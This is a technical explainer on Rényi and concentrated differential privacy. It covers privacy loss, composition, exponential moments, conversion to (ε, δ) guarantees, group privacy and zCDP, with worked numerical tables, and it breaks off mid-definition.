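# Rényi Differential Privacy and Concentrated Differential Privacy: Bounding One Moment of the Privacy Loss or All of Them

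## Differential privacy and the privacy loss of an output

Differential privacy is a mathematical standard for publishing results computed from personal data. It uses randomness in the computation to limit how much a published result can reveal about any one person. Its most prominent deployment, according to Sarwate, Calmon and colleagues (2025), in *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy*, was the 2020 US census, where it protected the published tables. Every release weakens privacy a little, so anyone who runs many computations on the same data needs a way to add up the effects. Rényi differential privacy and concentrated differential privacy are two closely related ways to do this. Both use averages of one random quantity, the privacy loss of an output.

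### The definition

Each record in a dataset belongs to one person, and two datasets are neighbouring if they differ in one person's record. A mechanism is a randomized algorithm that takes a dataset and releases an output. Differential privacy limits how far the distribution of outputs on a dataset x can differ from the distribution on a neighbour x′.

A mechanism M satisfies pure ε-differential privacy if, for all neighbouring x and x′ and every set S of possible outputs,

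Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

At ε = 0.1, one person's record can make an event at most about 11% more likely; at ε = 1, it can make the event at most about 2.72 times as likely. In *Rényi Differential Privacy*, Mironov (2017) interprets the inequality for someone deciding whether to withhold her record. Whichever outputs she considers bad, her decision changes the probability of a bad output by a factor of at most e^ε in either direction. This holds whatever an attacker already knows about her.

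The common relaxation, (ε, δ)-differential privacy, adds a small constant to the right-hand side:

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ.

People often summarize this definition as "ε-differential privacy except with probability δ". Mironov points out that this summary covers two different kinds of failure. In one, privacy degrades gradually, so the loss is somewhat above ε with probability δ/2, somewhat higher with probability δ/4, and so on. In the other, the mechanism exposes the secret completely with probability δ. A mechanism that publishes one record picked at random out of n satisfies the definition with δ = 1/n, so practitioners choose δ far below 1/n.

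### Three basic mechanisms

Most mechanisms compute a numerical query q, such as a count, and add random noise to the answer. The amount of noise they need depends on the query's sensitivity Δ, which is the largest change in q that swapping one person's record can cause. A count of people with some property has sensitivity 1.

- **Randomized response** handles a yes/no answer by reporting the true answer with probability p and the opposite answer with probability 1 − p. For p above one half it satisfies pure ε-differential privacy with ε = log(p/(1 − p)), where log is the natural logarithm, here and below.
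- **Laplace noise** is a random number whose density falls off exponentially on both sides of zero. Adding it to q(x) at scale Δ/ε gives pure ε-differential privacy.
- **Gaussian noise** is a random number from the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ². Adding it to q(x) gives no pure guarantee at any ε, because the ratio between two shifted bell curves grows without limit in the tails.

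Gaussian noise is nevertheless often the better choice. Its tails shrink much faster than those of Laplace noise with the same standard deviation. For a query that returns many numbers at once, Gaussian noise only has to scale with the Euclidean length of the change that one person can cause, while Laplace noise has to scale with the sum of the absolute changes, which can be much larger.

### The privacy loss

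Suppose M runs on x and releases y. The privacy loss of that output is

Z = log( Pr[M(x) = y] / Pr[M(x′) = y] ),

with probability densities in place of probabilities for continuous outputs. Since y is random, Z is a random variable. A positive value means that the output is likelier under the true dataset x than under its neighbour, and so is evidence for x; a negative value is evidence for the wrong dataset; at zero an observer learns nothing from y about which of the two it was.

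Randomized response with p = e/(1 + e) ≈ 0.731 reports the true answer with probability p and the opposite answer otherwise. If the answer is yes on the true dataset and no on its neighbour, the mechanism reports "yes" with probability 0.731 on the true dataset and 0.269 on the neighbour, so the loss of that output is log(0.731/0.269) = +1. The probabilities are reversed for "no", which has a loss of −1. On the true dataset, the privacy loss Z is +1 with probability 0.731 and −1 with probability 0.269, so its mean is 0.46.

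Pure ε-differential privacy is the same thing as Z never exceeding ε for any pair of neighbours. The relaxed version is a condition on the upper tail of Z. If Z exceeds ε with probability at most δ, then (ε, δ)-differential privacy follows, though the converse fails. Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, gives the exact relation. For a given ε, the smallest valid δ is the largest value, over neighbouring pairs, of

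E[ max(0, 1 − e^(ε − Z)) ],

where E denotes the average. Outputs with a loss below ε contribute nothing, outputs slightly above it contribute a fraction of their probability, and outputs with infinite loss contribute all of theirs.

With Gaussian noise, the privacy loss is itself normally distributed. When the two answers differ by the full sensitivity Δ, the loss has mean ρ = Δ²/(2σ²) and variance 2ρ. For example, if σ = Δ, the mean is 0.5 and the variance is 1.

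### Adding up losses

Composition means running several mechanisms on the same data and releasing all the outputs. If the mechanisms use independent randomness, the probability of a list of outputs is the product of the separate probabilities. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so the total privacy loss is

Z = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_k.

If every mechanism satisfies pure ε-differential privacy, each term is at most ε and the total is at most kε. This bound, called basic composition, cannot be improved in general for pure guarantees, but it is very pessimistic. For example, randomized response at ε = 0.1 reports the truth with probability 0.525. Basic composition bounds the total loss over 100 runs by 10, but the loss reaches 10 only if all 100 runs report the truth, which has probability about 10⁻²⁸. The total loss has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1.

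Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan exploited this gap in 2010 with the advanced composition theorem. In the slightly sharper form that Steinke proves, k mechanisms that each satisfy pure ε-differential privacy together satisfy (ε′, δ)-differential privacy for every δ between 0 and 1, with

ε′ = ½kε² + ε·√(2k·log(1/δ)).

*Concentrated Differential Privacy* (Dwork and Rothblum, 2016) explains the two terms as a mean and a spread. A single run has a mean loss of at most about ½ε², so k runs have a mean of at most ½kε², and the square-root term allows for fluctuations above it. For the 100 runs above and δ = 10⁻⁶, the formula gives 0.5 + 5.26 = 5.76 instead of the basic bound of 10. For large k, the fluctuations grow like √k while the basic bound grows like k, and most of the practical value of the (ε, δ) relaxation comes from that difference.

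### Exponential moments

To bound the chance that a sum of random losses is large, one needs a summary of each loss that adds up easily and reflects rare large values. The mean adds up easily but barely reflects them. If a mechanism has a loss of 20 with probability one in a million and a loss of practically zero otherwise, its mean loss is only about 0.00002.

An exponential moment of the privacy loss Z is the average of exp(λZ) for some fixed λ > 0. Raising λ gives more weight to rare large losses. For the same mechanism, the moment is 1.02 at λ = ½, close to its value of 1 when there is no loss, but it is 486 at λ = 1 and above 10¹¹ at λ = 2. If the loss has any chance of being infinite, every one of these moments is infinite, so a finite moment rules out any chance of total exposure.

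Another, more direct reason to average an exponential is that an output with loss Z multiplies an attacker's odds by e^Z, so e^Z is the natural measure of the damage. *Averaging risk*, by the privacy blogger Ted, describes a made-up mechanism whose mean loss is 3.4. A loss of 3.4 would multiply the odds by about 30, but the mechanism multiplies them by 68.5 on average.

The moments also behave well under composition. Because exp(λZ₁ + λZ₂) is the product of exp(λZ₁) and exp(λZ₂), and the average of a product of independent quantities is the product of their averages, the moments of independent mechanisms multiply. Their logarithms therefore add:

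log E[exp(λZ)] = log E[exp(λZ₁)] + … + log E[exp(λZ_k)].

If an analyst chooses each mechanism after seeing the earlier outputs, the losses are no longer independent. The sum of the worst-case log moments is still an upper bound on the log moment of the total loss, because each mechanism's bound holds whatever the earlier outputs were.

Getting from a moment back to a probability takes one line, known as Markov's inequality. Whenever Z is at least ε, exp(λZ) is at least exp(λε), so the average of exp(λZ) is at least exp(λε) times the probability of that event. Rearranged:

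Pr[Z ≥ ε] ≤ E[exp(λZ)] · exp(−λε).

With λ = 5, one run of randomized response has E[exp(5Z)] = 1.154, whose logarithm is 0.143, so the 100 runs together have a log moment of 14.3. The probability that the total loss reaches 5.76 is then at most exp(14.3 − 28.8), or about 5 in ten million, which is within the δ of 10⁻⁶ that advanced composition allows at the same ε. λ can be chosen freely, but a good choice depends on the threshold, because a λ that is too small gives little extra weight to large losses and one that is too large inflates the moment itself. The literature usually labels a moment by its order α = λ + 1, so this one has order 6.

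### Why one (ε, δ) pair is a poor record

Advanced composition handles pure mechanisms well. It fits Gaussian noise badly, and Gaussian noise is where much of the demand for accounting comes from. With normally distributed loss, the exact relation between ε and δ has a closed form, which Balle and Wang (2018), in *Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy*, established:

δ = Φ̄((ε − ρ)/√(2ρ)) − e^ε · Φ̄((ε + ρ)/√(2ρ)),

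where Φ̄(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds z. For a single release with σ = Δ, so that ρ = 0.5, the formula gives these pairs:

| ε | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| smallest δ | 0.127 | 0.021 | 0.0015 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁷ |

The same mechanism satisfies all five pairs and every pair in between. Recording only one of them discards information that matters under composition. Suppose an analyst makes ten such releases and records each as (4, 4.7 × 10⁻⁵). Basic composition gives ε = 40 at δ = 4.7 × 10⁻⁴. No theorem can lower the 40 from that record alone, because a much worse mechanism fits the same pair. That mechanism exposes the secret with probability 4.7 × 10⁻⁵ and otherwise has a loss of +4 in 98% of runs and −4 in the rest, so ten runs usually reach a total loss of 40. The total loss of ten Gaussian releases is instead normal with mean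 5 and variance 10, and the true ε at the same δ is about 14.8.

That example uses weak noise. With more noise per release, advanced composition recovers part of the difference, but not all of it. Bun and Steinke (2016), in *Concentrated Differential Privacy*, find that for k queries with Gaussian noise, the advanced composition theorem overstates ε by a factor on the order of √log(1/δ). At δ = 10⁻⁶ that factor is about 3.7, ignoring constants.

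Keeping several (ε, δ) pairs for each mechanism leaves the analyst to choose among them. Ten different mechanisms with five pairs each allow 5¹⁰ combinations, nearly ten million, and any of them might give the best total. Advanced composition adds another free choice of δ, so its result is also a curve, and the analyst has to pick from it before the next round. Mironov calls this a "combinatorial explosion of parameters".

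Even with a single pair per mechanism, the exact answer can be hard to compute. When all k mechanisms share the same ε, the worst-case total loss can take only k + 1 finite values, and Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath found the optimal formula in 2015. When the ε's differ, the total can take up to 2^k values. Murtagh and Vadhan (2015), in *The Complexity of Computing the Optimal Composition of Differential Privacy*, proved that computing the exact optimum is then #P-complete, even if every δ is zero. This makes it as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, for which no efficient algorithm is known. They also gave an efficient algorithm that approximates the optimum as closely as one likes. The deeper limit comes from the input, because even an optimal total for ten (ε, δ) pairs is the total for the worst mechanisms that fit those pairs, and Gaussian noise is not among them.

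With log moments, the analyst does not have to choose an (ε, δ) pair for each mechanism. At each λ, the mechanisms' log moments add, and the analyst converts the total to an (ε, δ) pair once, at the end. For Gaussian noise the log moment is exactly ρλ(λ + 1), so ten releases with the same ρ have the log moment of one release with ten times that ρ. Rényi differential privacy bounds the log moment at one stated order, rescaled to give the Rényi divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Concentrated differential privacy bounds the moments of all orders together.

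### The order of the founding papers

People now usually explain these definitions in the reverse of the order in which they appeared. Dwork and Rothblum introduced concentrated differential privacy in early 2016, as a bound on the mean of the privacy loss together with a bound on its spread. Within months, Bun and Steinke reformulated it in terms of Rényi divergence and named their version zero-concentrated differential privacy. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the moments accountant, which adds up log moments over the steps of training a neural network. For one run of 10,000 steps, it reduced the total ε from 9.34 to 1.26 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Steinke describes the accountant as Rényi differential privacy in all but name, since the link to Rényi divergence came later. In 2017 Mironov, who helped develop the accountant, turned its method into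 a privacy definition. He noted that the concentrated definitions require a linear bound on all positive moments, while his applies to one moment at a time.

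## Rényi differential privacy: a bound on one moment

Rényi differential privacy measures how far apart two output distributions are with a quantity that Alfréd Rényi defined in 1961, decades before anyone had a use for it in privacy. Write P for the distribution of a mechanism's output on a dataset x, and Q for the distribution on a neighbouring dataset x′. For an order α above 1, the Rényi divergence of P from Q is

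D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log E_Q[ (P(y)/Q(y))^α ],

where E_Q is the average over outputs y drawn from Q.

This formula averages over the neighbour x′, while the privacy loss Z describes outputs on the true dataset x. To switch, note that averaging any quantity g(y) under P gives the same result as averaging g(y) · P(y)/Q(y) under Q, because the extra factor replaces Q's weights with P's. The formula contains α factors of P(y)/Q(y). Spending one of them on the switch leaves α − 1 factors and an average under P. Since P(y)/Q(y) is e^Z, the divergence becomes

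D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) · log E[ exp((α − 1)Z) ].

The Rényi divergence of order α is the log moment from the previous section at λ = α − 1, divided by λ. Dividing by λ puts the divergence on the same scale as the privacy loss Z. For example, if Z equaled c on every output, the divergence would be c at every order.

A mechanism M satisfies (α, ε)-Rényi differential privacy, or (α, ε)-RDP, if D_α(M(x)‖M(x′)) ≤ ε for all neighbouring x and x′. In terms of the loss, this requires

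E[ exp((α − 1)Z) ] ≤ exp((α − 1)ε)

for every neighbouring pair. The ε here caps a kind of average, whereas the ε of pure differential privacy caps the maximum, so the same number can stand for very different protection.

"Every neighbouring pair" includes each pair in both directions, x against x′ and x′ against x, and the two divergences can differ greatly. Suppose a mechanism adds Gaussian noise with variance 2 on one dataset and 1 on its neighbour, and its output has the same mean on both. By a formula in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (van Erven and Harremoës, 2012), the divergence at order 1.5 is 0.12 when the dataset with variance 1 is the true one and 0.35 when the dataset with variance 2 is. The second divergence is infinite from order 2 upwards, while the first is finite at every order. *On Inherent Privacy of Posterior Sampling* (Zhou and Liu, 2026) describes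 the same asymmetry in Bayesian statistics. It studies the privacy of releasing, with no added noise, one random draw from a posterior, the distribution of a model's parameters given the data. When neighbouring datasets differ by the addition or removal of a record, the divergence can be finite over different ranges of orders in the two directions.

### What the order does

An output multiplies an attacker's odds by e^Z, and exp(D_α) is an average of that factor. The order α determines the type of average. Ted points out that order 2 gives the arithmetic mean, order 3 the quadratic mean and order 4 the cubic mean. For the made-up mechanism with a mean loss of 3.4, the average approaches 30 as the order approaches 1, is 68.5 at order 2 and 90.4 at order 3, and approaches the largest possible factor, 150, as the order grows.

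The divergence never falls as the order rises. To see why, take orders 1 < α < β and let r = (β − 1)/(α − 1), which is above 1. Raising to the power r is a convex operation, and for a convex function the average of the values is at least the value at the average (Jensen's inequality). Hence

E[ exp((β − 1)Z) ] = E[ (exp((α − 1)Z))^r ] ≥ ( E[ exp((α − 1)Z) ] )^r,

and taking logarithms and dividing by β − 1 gives D_β ≥ D_α. A mechanism that satisfies (α, ε)-RDP therefore satisfies the same bound at every lower order. About higher orders the bound implies nothing.

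As α falls to 1, the divergence tends to the mean privacy loss E[Z], which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, provided that the divergence is finite at some order above 1. To see why, let λ = α − 1. For tiny λ, the average of exp(λZ) is about 1 + λE[Z], so its logarithm is about λE[Z], and dividing by λ leaves E[Z]. The condition can fail even when the mean loss is small. Van Erven and Harremoës give an example in which P has density e^(−2|x|) and Q is a standard normal distribution. The mean loss is only 0.17, but the divergence is infinite at every order above 1 because the ratio of the densities grows like exp(x²/2) in the tails.

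As α goes to infinity, the divergence tends to the largest possible loss, m. It never exceeds m. For any η > 0, the loss is at least m − η with some probability q > 0, so the average of exp(λZ) is at least q · exp(λ(m − η)) and the divergence is at least m − η − log(1/q)/λ. The last term vanishes as λ grows, and η can be arbitrarily small. Pure ε-differential privacy is therefore exactly (∞, ε)-RDP, and by monotonicity it implies (α, ε)-RDP at every order. Randomized response with p = 0.731, which has a maximum loss of 1, has divergence 0.46 as the order tends to 1, 0.74 at order 2 and 0.97 at order 10.

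### From one order to a tail bound

If M satisfies (α, ε)-RDP, Markov's inequality gives, for any threshold z,

Pr[Z ≥ z] ≤ E[ exp((α − 1)Z) ] · exp(−(α − 1)z) ≤ exp(−(α − 1)(z − ε)).

Mironov uses the pair (10, 0.1) as a running example. Under it, the probability that an output more than doubles an attacker's odds, which is a loss above 0.69, is at most 0.5%. The probability of a loss above 2 is at most 4 in a hundred million. (The paper prints the odds version of this bound with a misplaced exponent, which makes no difference at order 2 but does at every other order.)

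A finite bound at any order above 1 also rules out outputs that reveal a person's data with certainty, since any chance of an infinite privacy loss makes the moment infinite. The mechanism that publishes one random record out of n therefore does not satisfy RDP at any order with a finite ε.

Without that, a bound at a single order can allow rare, large losses. The mechanism from the previous section has a loss of 20 with probability one in a million and almost no loss otherwise. Its divergence is 0.04 at order 1.5, which looks like strong privacy, but 6.2 at order 2 and 13 at order 3. An analyst who recorded only order 1.5 would miss the problem, although the tail bound would still be true, since it allows a loss of 20 with probability up to 5 in 100,000.

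The tail bound from RDP at a fixed order falls exponentially in z. Concentrated differential privacy requires the divergence to stay below a straight line ρα at every order, so its tail bound falls like that of a normal distribution, as exp(−(z − ρ)²/(4ρ)). Steinke calls the first kind of tail subexponential and the second subgaussian. With ρ = 0.1, the line passes through 1 at order 10. Concentrated differential privacy then bounds the probability of a loss above 3 by about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰, while (10, 1)-RDP alone gives a bound of only 1.5 × 10⁻⁸. Some mechanisms have the heavier tail, including the example with variances 2 and 1, where the loss grows with the square of the noise and the probability of a loss above z falls roughly like e^(−z). That mechanism satisfies RDP at every order below 2, but no line ρα bounds its divergence at every order.

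### The basic conversion to (ε, δ)

Setting the right-hand side of the tail bound equal to δ and solving for z gives the threshold that the loss exceeds with probability at most δ. By the tail condition from the previous section, (α, ε(α))-RDP therefore implies (ε′, δ)-differential privacy for every δ between 0 and 1, with

ε′ = ε(α) + log(1/δ)/(α − 1).

Mironov proves that the probability of an event under M(x) is at most e^ε′ times its probability under M(x′) or δ, whichever is larger. This is slightly stronger than the definition, which only requires the probability to be at most the sum of the two.

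At δ = 10⁻⁶ the pair (10, 0.1) converts to ε′ = 0.1 + 13.8/9 = 1.64. Nearly all of this comes from the second term, which is added when a bound on an average is converted into a statement about rare events. A higher order makes that term smaller but raises ε(α), so an analyst who knows the bound at many orders computes ε′ at each and keeps the smallest. For one release with Gaussian noise at σ = Δ, where ε(α) = α/2, order 2 gives 14.8 and order 32 gives 16.4. The best order, α ≈ 6.3, gives 5.76. The exact value from the formula of Balle and Wang is just under 5, and sharper conversions close part of the gap.

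The best order α depends on δ. A smaller δ enlarges the second term and raises the best α, so it helps to choose α after all the mechanisms have run.

### Composition

If the first mechanism satisfies (α, ε₁)-RDP and the second satisfies (α, ε₂)-RDP, releasing both outputs satisfies (α, ε₁ + ε₂)-RDP. The second mechanism may depend on the first output y₁, provided that it satisfies its bound for each fixed value of y₁. The total loss is Z₁ + Z₂, where Z₂ is the loss of the second output given y₁. Averaging first over the second output and then over the first,

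E[ exp((α − 1)(Z₁ + Z₂)) ] = E[ exp((α − 1)Z₁) · E[ exp((α − 1)Z₂) | y₁ ] ].

The inner average is at most exp((α − 1)ε₂) for every y₁, so we can factor this bound out of the outer average. The remaining outer average is at most exp((α − 1)ε₁). The whole expression is therefore at most exp((α − 1)(ε₁ + ε₂)), as claimed.

The two bounds must refer to the same order. If an analyst has (α₁, ε₁) for one mechanism and (α₂, ε₂) for the other, monotonicity lets her lower the higher order to match, and the sum then holds only at the smaller order. Mironov adds that the releases need not be coordinated, or even computed on the same version of the dataset. Two hospital departments that publish separate statistics about the same patients can add their ε values. For mechanisms that run independently, the divergence between the joint distributions on any given pair of datasets exactly equals the sum of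 the separate divergences.

### Post-processing

No computation on the output alone can increase the Rényi divergence, so anything derived from an RDP release satisfies the same RDP bound. This is the data processing inequality, and it again follows from convexity. Suppose a function g maps several outputs to one result. The likelihood ratio of that result is the average of those outputs' ratios, weighted by their probabilities under Q. The divergence raises ratios to the power α before averaging them, so by convexity, averaging some of them beforehand cannot increase the divergence.

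Post-processing is useful in practice in the setting of Zhou and Liu, where a single draw of a model's parameters determines a complete predictor. Any number of predictions or synthetic records can be computed from that draw without increasing the privacy bound. A second draw would be a second release, and its bound would add to the first.

### Groups

Members of a family or household often share the facts that a dataset records, so it matters what a guarantee for one person implies for a group. Under pure differential privacy, ε grows in proportion to the size of the group. Under RDP, the bound also grows with the group, but the order at which it holds shrinks.

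If x, x′ and x″ are datasets, each differing from the next in one person's record, the loss of an output between x and x″ is the sum of its loss between x and x′ and its loss between x′ and x″. Both terms depend on the same output, so they are not independent, and the composition argument does not apply. Hölder's inequality, which bounds the average of a product, still works, but it requires higher moments of the two terms than the moment it bounds, of roughly twice the order with an even split.

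Mironov packages this as a rule for groups of 2^c people. If M satisfies (α, ε)-RDP and α is at least 2^(c+1), then for such groups M satisfies (α/2^c, 3^c·ε)-RDP. The factor 3 is a rounded figure. The inequality in the proof gives 1 + (α − 1)/(α − 2) for each doubling, which is 2.5 at α = 4 and close to 2 at high orders. Starting from (32, 0.1)-RDP for one person, the two versions give these bounds:

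| Group size | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order that remains | 32 | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Bound from Mironov's rule | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 8.1 |
| Bound from the inequality in the proof | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.42 | 0.91 | 2.28 |

Pure differential privacy with ε = 0.1 would give 1.6 for a group of sixteen people. The RDP bound of 2.28 is not much worse, but it holds only at order 2, where converting it to (ε, δ)-differential privacy at δ = 10⁻⁶ adds 13.8. A bound at one moderate order therefore soon becomes useless as the group grows.

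An analyst who knows the bound at every order can get a tighter result. Steinke states the inequality with a free parameter that changes how much each of the two steps contributes to the bound. For Gaussian noise, doubling the distance between the two answers increases the divergence fourfold. Optimizing the parameter gives exactly this increase, while Mironov's rule gives a sixfold increase.

### The RDP curve and its list of orders

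One pair (α, ε) describes a mechanism poorly, because higher orders give larger bounds but add a smaller term in the conversion to (ε, δ)-differential privacy. The blog post *Tight RDP & zCDP Bounds from Pure DP* recommends thinking of the guarantee as a function ε(α) that gives a bound at every order. This function is the RDP curve, which Mironov calls the budget curve. Under composition, the curves add at each order.

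In practice, software stores the curve at a fixed list of orders. Each mechanism contributes a row of numbers, and the rows add column by column. Suppose an analyst releases one count with Gaussian noise at σ = 2Δ and one yes/no answer by randomized response with p = 0.731, and wants the total at δ = 10⁻⁶:

| Order α | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | ∞ |
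| Randomized response | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Sum | 0.99 | 1.40 | 1.96 | 2.98 | 4.99 | ∞ |
| ε′ at δ = 10⁻⁶ | 14.80 | 6.00 | 3.93 | 3.90 | 5.44 | ∞ |

The answer is the smallest entry in the last row, 3.90. The column for order ∞ tracks pure differential privacy. It is infinite here because the noise is Gaussian, but for a composition of pure mechanisms it would give the basic composition total.

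Mironov tested how much such a list loosens the bound. He combined randomized response with p = 0.52, Laplace noise of scale 20 and Gaussian noise with σ = 10 on queries of sensitivity 1, and repeated this mechanism up to 100 times. He then bounded how much the probability of an event could grow between neighbouring datasets, using either the best possible order or the best of 13 fixed orders. The fixed orders were ∞ and twelve values from 1.5 to 64, spaced more widely towards the top. The two sets of bounds were nearly identical.

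The list matters a little more in the example with two releases. The best order there is about 11.4, between 8 and 16 on the list, and it gives ε = 3.72, so the table overstates ε by about 5%. Adding order 11 to the list removes almost all of the difference. Interpolating between the recorded columns would not help. The log moment is convex in the order, so a straight line between two recorded values is a valid bound for the orders in between, but the converted ε′ is always smallest at one end of that line. The analyst therefore has to record the extra order from the start, for every mechanism.

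### Bad outcomes and the baseline objection

RDP gives a weaker version of the "bad outcomes" guarantee, in which the factor e^ε no longer holds for every event alike. For any set S of outputs,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ ( e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] )^((α − 1)/α).

Post-processing gives a short proof. Reduce the output to a single fact, whether it falls in S, and write p and q for the probabilities of this under x and x′. The divergence between the reduced outputs is still at most ε, so

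p^α · q^(1 − α) + (1 − p)^α · (1 − q)^(1 − α) ≤ e^((α − 1)ε).

Dropping the second term on the left and solving for p gives the bound. Exchanging x and x′ gives a lower bound on p, e^(−ε) · q^(α/(α − 1)).

Mironov works out the ranges for (10, 0.1)-RDP. The middle column shows what pure differential privacy with ε = 0.1 allows:

| Probability on one dataset | Range on the neighbour, pure ε = 0.1 | Range on the neighbour, (10, 0.1)-RDP |
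|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.452 to 0.553 | 0.419 to 0.586 |
| 0.001 | 0.00090 to 0.00111 | 0.00042 to 0.00218 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.905 × 10⁻⁶ to 1.105 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.195 × 10⁻⁶ to 4.36 × 10⁻⁶ |

A probability of one half changes by less than a fifth, but a one-in-a-million risk could more than quadruple. As the original probability q approaches zero, the permitted factor of increase grows without limit, like q^(−1/α).

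The range is this wide partly because the formula is loose. At ε = 0 the two distributions must be identical, yet the bound would still let an event's probability rise from 0.5 to 0.536. Mironov lists this as an open problem. The bound is loose because its derivation drops a term. Keeping that term narrows the range for an event of probability 0.5 from 0.419–0.586 to about 0.421–0.579. For rare events the term is close to 1 and the right-hand side is 2.46, so keeping the term tightens those limits too, but the permitted factor still grows as the event gets rarer.

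The objection that follows from the table is that a person can't use an RDP guarantee without knowing how likely the bad outcome was to begin with. Mironov accepts this objection when comparing RDP with pure differential privacy, and calls the RDP guarantee "conceptually weaker and more onerous in application". His reply compares RDP with (ε, δ)-differential privacy, which practitioners would otherwise use with Gaussian noise. The usefulness of that guarantee also depends on the baseline, because δ may be much larger than the event's original probability. Suppose an event has probability 10⁻⁹ on one dataset. Under (10, 0.1)-RDP, its probability on the neighbour is at most 8.7 × 10⁻⁹. Converting the same guarantee at δ = 10⁻⁶ gives a bound slightly above 10⁻⁶, which is over a hundred times as large. Choosing δ to suit this event lowers the bound to 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, but the analyst can only choose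 it well if she knows the baseline.

Mironov also argues that a bound in terms of the baseline probability is easier to read. For n mechanisms that each satisfy pure ε-differential privacy, he derives from their RDP curves that an event with baseline probability q becomes at most exp(2ε·√(n·log(1/q))) times as likely, with no δ to choose. He compared bounds for randomized response with p = 0.51 and for Laplace noise of scale 20, over 1 to 250 repetitions. This formula was consistently looser than the standard advanced composition theorem with δ chosen optimally. A bound computed from each mechanism's own RDP curve, using the best order for each baseline, was tighter than both. The advantage over (ε, δ) therefore depends on keeping the curve, which cannot be recovered from a converted pair.

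## Concentrated differential privacy: a linear bound on every moment

An RDP curve can have almost any rising shape, so an analyst has to store its value at each order. Concentrated differential privacy fixes the shape of the bound in advance. It requires the privacy loss to vary no more widely than the normally distributed loss that Gaussian noise produces, so one or two numbers bound the moments of every order.

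### A small mean and a subgaussian spread

The advanced composition theorem bounds a total loss by its mean plus an allowance for fluctuations. Dwork and Rothblum turned those two quantities into a definition. A mechanism satisfies (μ, τ)-concentrated differential privacy if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets, its privacy loss Z has

E[Z] ≤ μ and E[ exp(λ(Z − E[Z])) ] ≤ exp(λ²τ²/2) for every real number λ.

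Bun and Steinke call this version mean-concentrated differential privacy, or mCDP, to separate it from their own.

The second condition means that Z − E[Z], the deviation of the loss from its mean, is subgaussian with parameter τ. A normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation τ has exponential moments of exactly exp(λ²τ²/2). A variable is subgaussian if its exponential moments never exceed these, and its tails are then about as thin as normal ones. For a subgaussian X and any t > 0, Markov's inequality gives

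Pr[X ≥ tτ] ≤ exp(λ²τ²/2 − λtτ).

Setting λ = t/τ minimizes the right-hand side, which becomes exp(−t²/2). Negative values of λ give the same bound for the lower tail. The privacy loss therefore exceeds its mean by 5τ or more with probability at most 4 in a million, whatever its exact distribution.

The parameter τ is at least the standard deviation of the loss but can be much larger. For the earlier mechanism with a loss of 20 in one run out of a million and practically no loss otherwise, the standard deviation is 0.02, but the smallest τ that works is about 3.8 because τ must also account for the rare event. Some losses have no valid τ, such as the one in the earlier example with noise variances 2 and 1.

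The Gaussian mechanism fits the definition exactly because its privacy loss is normal. With τ = Δ/σ, the loss has mean τ²/2 and standard deviation τ, so the mechanism satisfies (τ²/2, τ)-mCDP.

Under composition, the means and the squares of the τ's both add, even if the analyst picks each mechanism after seeing earlier outputs. A hundred Gaussian releases, each with τ = 0.1, have a total mean of 0.5 and a total τ of 1.

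Dwork and Rothblum designed the definition for analysts who run many computations and care more about the cumulative loss than about the loss from any single computation. Noise with standard deviation √n/ε is enough to answer n counting queries with a total τ of ε. The usual method for (ε, δ)-differential privacy needs noise larger by a factor of about √(2 log(1/δ)), which is 5.3 at δ = 10⁻⁶. Part of this gain comes from a weaker guarantee. With the smaller noise, the total loss exceeds ε in roughly one run out of six when ε is small, and anyone who wants an (ε, δ) guarantee still needs the larger noise.

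### The linear bound

Bun and Steinke replaced the two conditions with one. A mechanism satisfies ρ-zero-concentrated differential privacy, or ρ-zCDP, if

D_α(M(x)‖M(x′)) ≤ ρα

for all neighbouring x and x′ and every order α above 1. Here D_α is the Rényi divergence, so the whole RDP curve has to lie on or below a straight line through the origin with slope ρ.

The divergence has a linear bound, ρα. The logarithm of the moment is α − 1 times the divergence, so its bound is (α − 1)ρα, which is quadratic in α. With λ = α − 1, this bound is ρλ + ρλ². A normal variable with mean m and variance v has log moment mλ + vλ²/2, which equals the bound when m = ρ and v = 2ρ. The privacy loss under Gaussian noise has this mean and variance when ρ = Δ²/(2σ²). A mechanism therefore satisfies ρ-zCDP when no exponential moment of its loss is larger than the same moment under that Gaussian noise.

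The table uses ρ = 0.5, which is Gaussian noise at σ = Δ, and adds randomized response with p = 0.731 for comparison:

| Order α | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bound ρα on the divergence | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Quadratic bound (α − 1)ρα on the log moment | 1 | 6 | 28 | 120 |
| Divergence of Gaussian noise | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Divergence of randomized response | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

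The Rényi divergence of Gaussian noise equals the linear bound at every order. Randomized response also satisfies 0.5-zCDP, but its divergence levels off near 1 while the bound keeps growing, so the bound greatly overstates its divergence at high orders. *Statistical Proof as a Window into Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes ρ as a scalar summary of the full curve and raises the question of how much information this summary loses when the noise is not Gaussian.

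The "zero" in zCDP refers to the point from which the definition measures the loss. mCDP measures deviations from the loss's mean and limits the mean with a separate condition. zCDP bounds the moments of Z itself, so the loss must concentrate around zero, and the mean needs no separate condition. As the order falls to 1, the linear bound implies a mean loss of at most ρ.

Bun and Steinke also define a two-parameter form, (ξ, ρ)-zCDP, in which the line may start above the origin:

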